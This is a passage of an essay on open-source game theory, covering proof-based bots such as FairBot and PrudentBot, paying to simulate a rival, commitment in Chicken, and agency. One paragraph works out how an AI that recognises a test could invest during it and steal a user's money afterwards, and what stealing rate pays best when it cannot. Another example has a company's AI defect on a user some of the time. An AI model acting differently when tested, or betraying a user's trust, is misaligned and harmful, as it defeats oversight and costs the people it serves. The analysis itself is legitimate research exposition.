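The outcome also depends on which proof the program searches for. If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its rival defects, two copies of it will defect against each other. The argument for this has the same three steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

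A real program can't search for proofs forever, so Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. Andrew Critch and colleagues had shown that a FairBot with such a limit still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have now written the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Cooper and colleagues raise the more practical concern that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a rival that is a large neural network.

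FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the rival cooperates with it and that the rival defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom when the rival is FairBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic alone can't be used to show that no such proof exists.

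Each row shows what a program gets against the four rivals:

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot, or any best-responder | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but this result depends on which rivals are in the table. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 1. No program can be best against every possible rival, because somebody can always write a rival that punishes it.

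PrudentBot's second condition resembles a causal test of the rival, since it checks whether the rival would act differently against a different program. CooperateBot wouldn't, so PrudentBot gains nothing by cooperating with it. Barasz and colleagues argue that defecting against CooperateBot isn't unfair by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it technically counts as cooperating, yet nobody thinks the host should infect friends in return.

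PrudentBot and FairBot play well, but the case for calling them agents is weaker. Barasz and colleagues call them agents, but they use the word for any formula of arithmetic with at most one free variable. Filan remarks that Tennenholtz's program doesn't compute expected utility, because its rule is hard-coded. The same is true of FairBot, whose code doesn't include the payoffs. If an experimenter swapped the meanings of the two outputs, so that "cooperate" counted as defection, two FairBots would still output "cooperate" and get 1 each. FairBot does respond to the rival's decision rule, but it receives that rule as an input, just as the table version receives the rival's platform.

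### Paying to simulate the rival

These results assume that both sides can read each other's code and that there is no penalty for doing so. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) drops both assumptions. In its games, only one player can simulate the other, and a penalty is subtracted from that player's payoff if it does. The simulator learns the other player's exact action and plays the best response to it.

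In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in the bank and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses everything and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank. Paying $7,000 to simulate the AI lets her find out what it will do.

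If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always make the AI cooperate, and she would be wasting her $7,000. In the new equilibrium, Bobble makes the AI defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Blind trust then costs her 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, the same as a simulation. Defecting brings Bobble $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and both are better off than before, Alice by $16,250 and Bobble by $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble's AI defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often.

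Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that something similar happens whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. If simulation takes few enough resources, some equilibrium is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. They also prove that determining whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is computationally hard.

Simulating a rival's choice can hurt both players. Suppose two people are considering starting a business together, and one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other could steal the money by simulating the choice of password. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profits.

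In Chicken, simulation can hurt the simulator. Suppose somebody pays our government to simulate its rival. Our government then always simulates and plays the best response, so the rival escalates and our government gets 1. The payment removes the two other equilibria that exist without simulation. In one, our government escalates and gets 4. In the other, both governments escalate half the time and average 2.

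In a later paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) let the simulator see only the probabilities with which the other player acts. In their version of the trust game, if Alice, the simulator, trusts Bob and he cooperates, each gains 20. If he defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time would earn him more, and Alice would still trust it. He can lower the rate to about 83%, where Alice only just breaks even by trusting the robot. Because simulating also reduces her payoff, she walks away instead. Simulation helps again if Alice can also trust Bob partially, with smaller gains and losses. The robot must then cooperate about 88% of the time, or she will switch to partial trust.

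All this requires that the simulated program can't tell a simulation from the real interaction. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of an AI that gets a payoff of 1 for investing a user's money and 3 for stealing it. The user tests the AI once and gives it nothing if it steals in the test. An AI that recognised the test would invest during it, steal afterwards and get 3. An AI that can't recognise the test, and steals with probability s each time, gets (1 − s)(1 + 2s) on average. This is highest when it steals a quarter of the time, which gives an average of 9/8.

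*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers repeated tests, which catch more bad programs and discourage bad behaviour. In the investment example, a second test is enough to stop the stealing, because (1 − s)²(1 + 2s) is highest when s is 0. Duclaux and colleagues vary how much two programs learn about each other in the prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when programs with higher payoffs spread through a population.

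### Best response or commitment

Decision theorists disagree about how a good agent should play Chicken. Some hold that it should learn what it can about its rival and then play the best response. Others hold that it should choose in advance the decision rule it expects to do best across all the rivals it might meet, and then follow that rule even when it requires an action that now looks bad. Decision theorists call the second approach updateless.

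The argument for choosing in advance is that if every program backs down when a rival escalates, programmers will submit rivals that escalate. A sufficient chance of war would prevent this. Suppose our program backs down if it predicts that the rival will back down, and escalates with probability 0.3 if it predicts escalation. A rival that escalates then averages 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get by backing down. Any probability above 1/4 makes escalating worse for the rival than backing down.

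The other side replies that a deterrent works only on somebody who takes it into account. If the rival's programmer never heard of our program, the rival will escalate anyway, and we will average 0.7 by escalating too, when we could have had 1 by backing down. The rival's code is already fixed when our program reads it, so escalating only lowers our payoff.

Both arguments are sound, and which program does better depends on the rivals. Suppose every rival would escalate against a best-responder, and a share x of them would back down against the deterrent. The best-responder always gets 1, while the deterrent averages 3x + 0.7(1 − x), which is higher than 1 if x is above about 13%.

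That calculation requires a good estimate of x before meeting the rivals. The updateless approach is most vulnerable here, because a rule chosen early is only as good as its author's guesses about the other players, who are among the hardest things to predict. Early commitment can also lead to conflict. If the advantage goes to whoever commits first, each side has a reason to commit before it has thought about the other, and if both do, both can end up escalating. They may even avoid learning about each other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that ignorance can be an advantage in strategy. In Chicken, a government that can't read its rival's code can't give way in response to it.

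The two sides also disagree about what a player should hold fixed when choosing its best response. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with numbers that players adjust gradually. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' numbers, γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number, and σ converts any number into a probability. Each player changes its own number in the direction that raises its own payoff.

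If γ is 0, changing θ₁ affects only player 1's behaviour, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players learn to defect. If γ is positive, raising θ₁ also makes player 2 more likely to cooperate. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. Players who start out cooperating half the time move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

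(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7. In our version of Chicken, where backing down counts as cooperation, it is 0, so any positive dependence is enough. The formula covers only the first steps of learning, and Todorov and colleagues have to check separately whether the players end up in an equilibrium. These players are as selfish as any best-responder, but they cooperate because each one's choice of θ affects what the other does. Our best-responder chose its action after the rival's code had already fixed the rival's action.

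### Agents that choose badly

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes program games from the standpoint of principals, the people who design programs to act for them. A principal who expects to face a best-responder in Chicken does best to submit the one-line program, since 4 is the highest payoff in the game. The principal is the agent who made this rational choice, because the principal compared the options and would have submitted something else under different payoffs. The program doesn't compare options, and it would play the same way whatever the payoffs were.

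The best-responder, by contrast, predicts, compares and adapts, yet it can be a poor program to submit. Doing badly would not make it less of an agent, just as a beginner who loses every game of chess is no less an agent than a grandmaster.

A program that does not best-respond can also count as an agent. Suppose the deterrent program calculates its probability of escalating from the payoffs. If the payoff for mutual backing down were 3.5 instead of 3, a probability just above 1/8 would be enough to deter the rival, and the program would lower its probability accordingly. It therefore passes the causal test for that change. Adding the best-response assumption in Kenton and colleagues' proofs to the definition of an agent would exclude the deterrent program because of a feature that can make it more successful.

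A bad result doesn't always show that a program chose badly. Filan points out that someone can make any decision rule look foolish by punishing whoever uses it, as TrollBot does to PrudentBot. Oesterheld answers that most people would call a test fair only if the outcome depends on what a player does, not on how it decides. The one-line program is fair in this sense because it escalates against everyone and never reads its rival's code. So an unfair test doesn't explain the best-responder's payoff of 1, but no other program would have got more against that rival.
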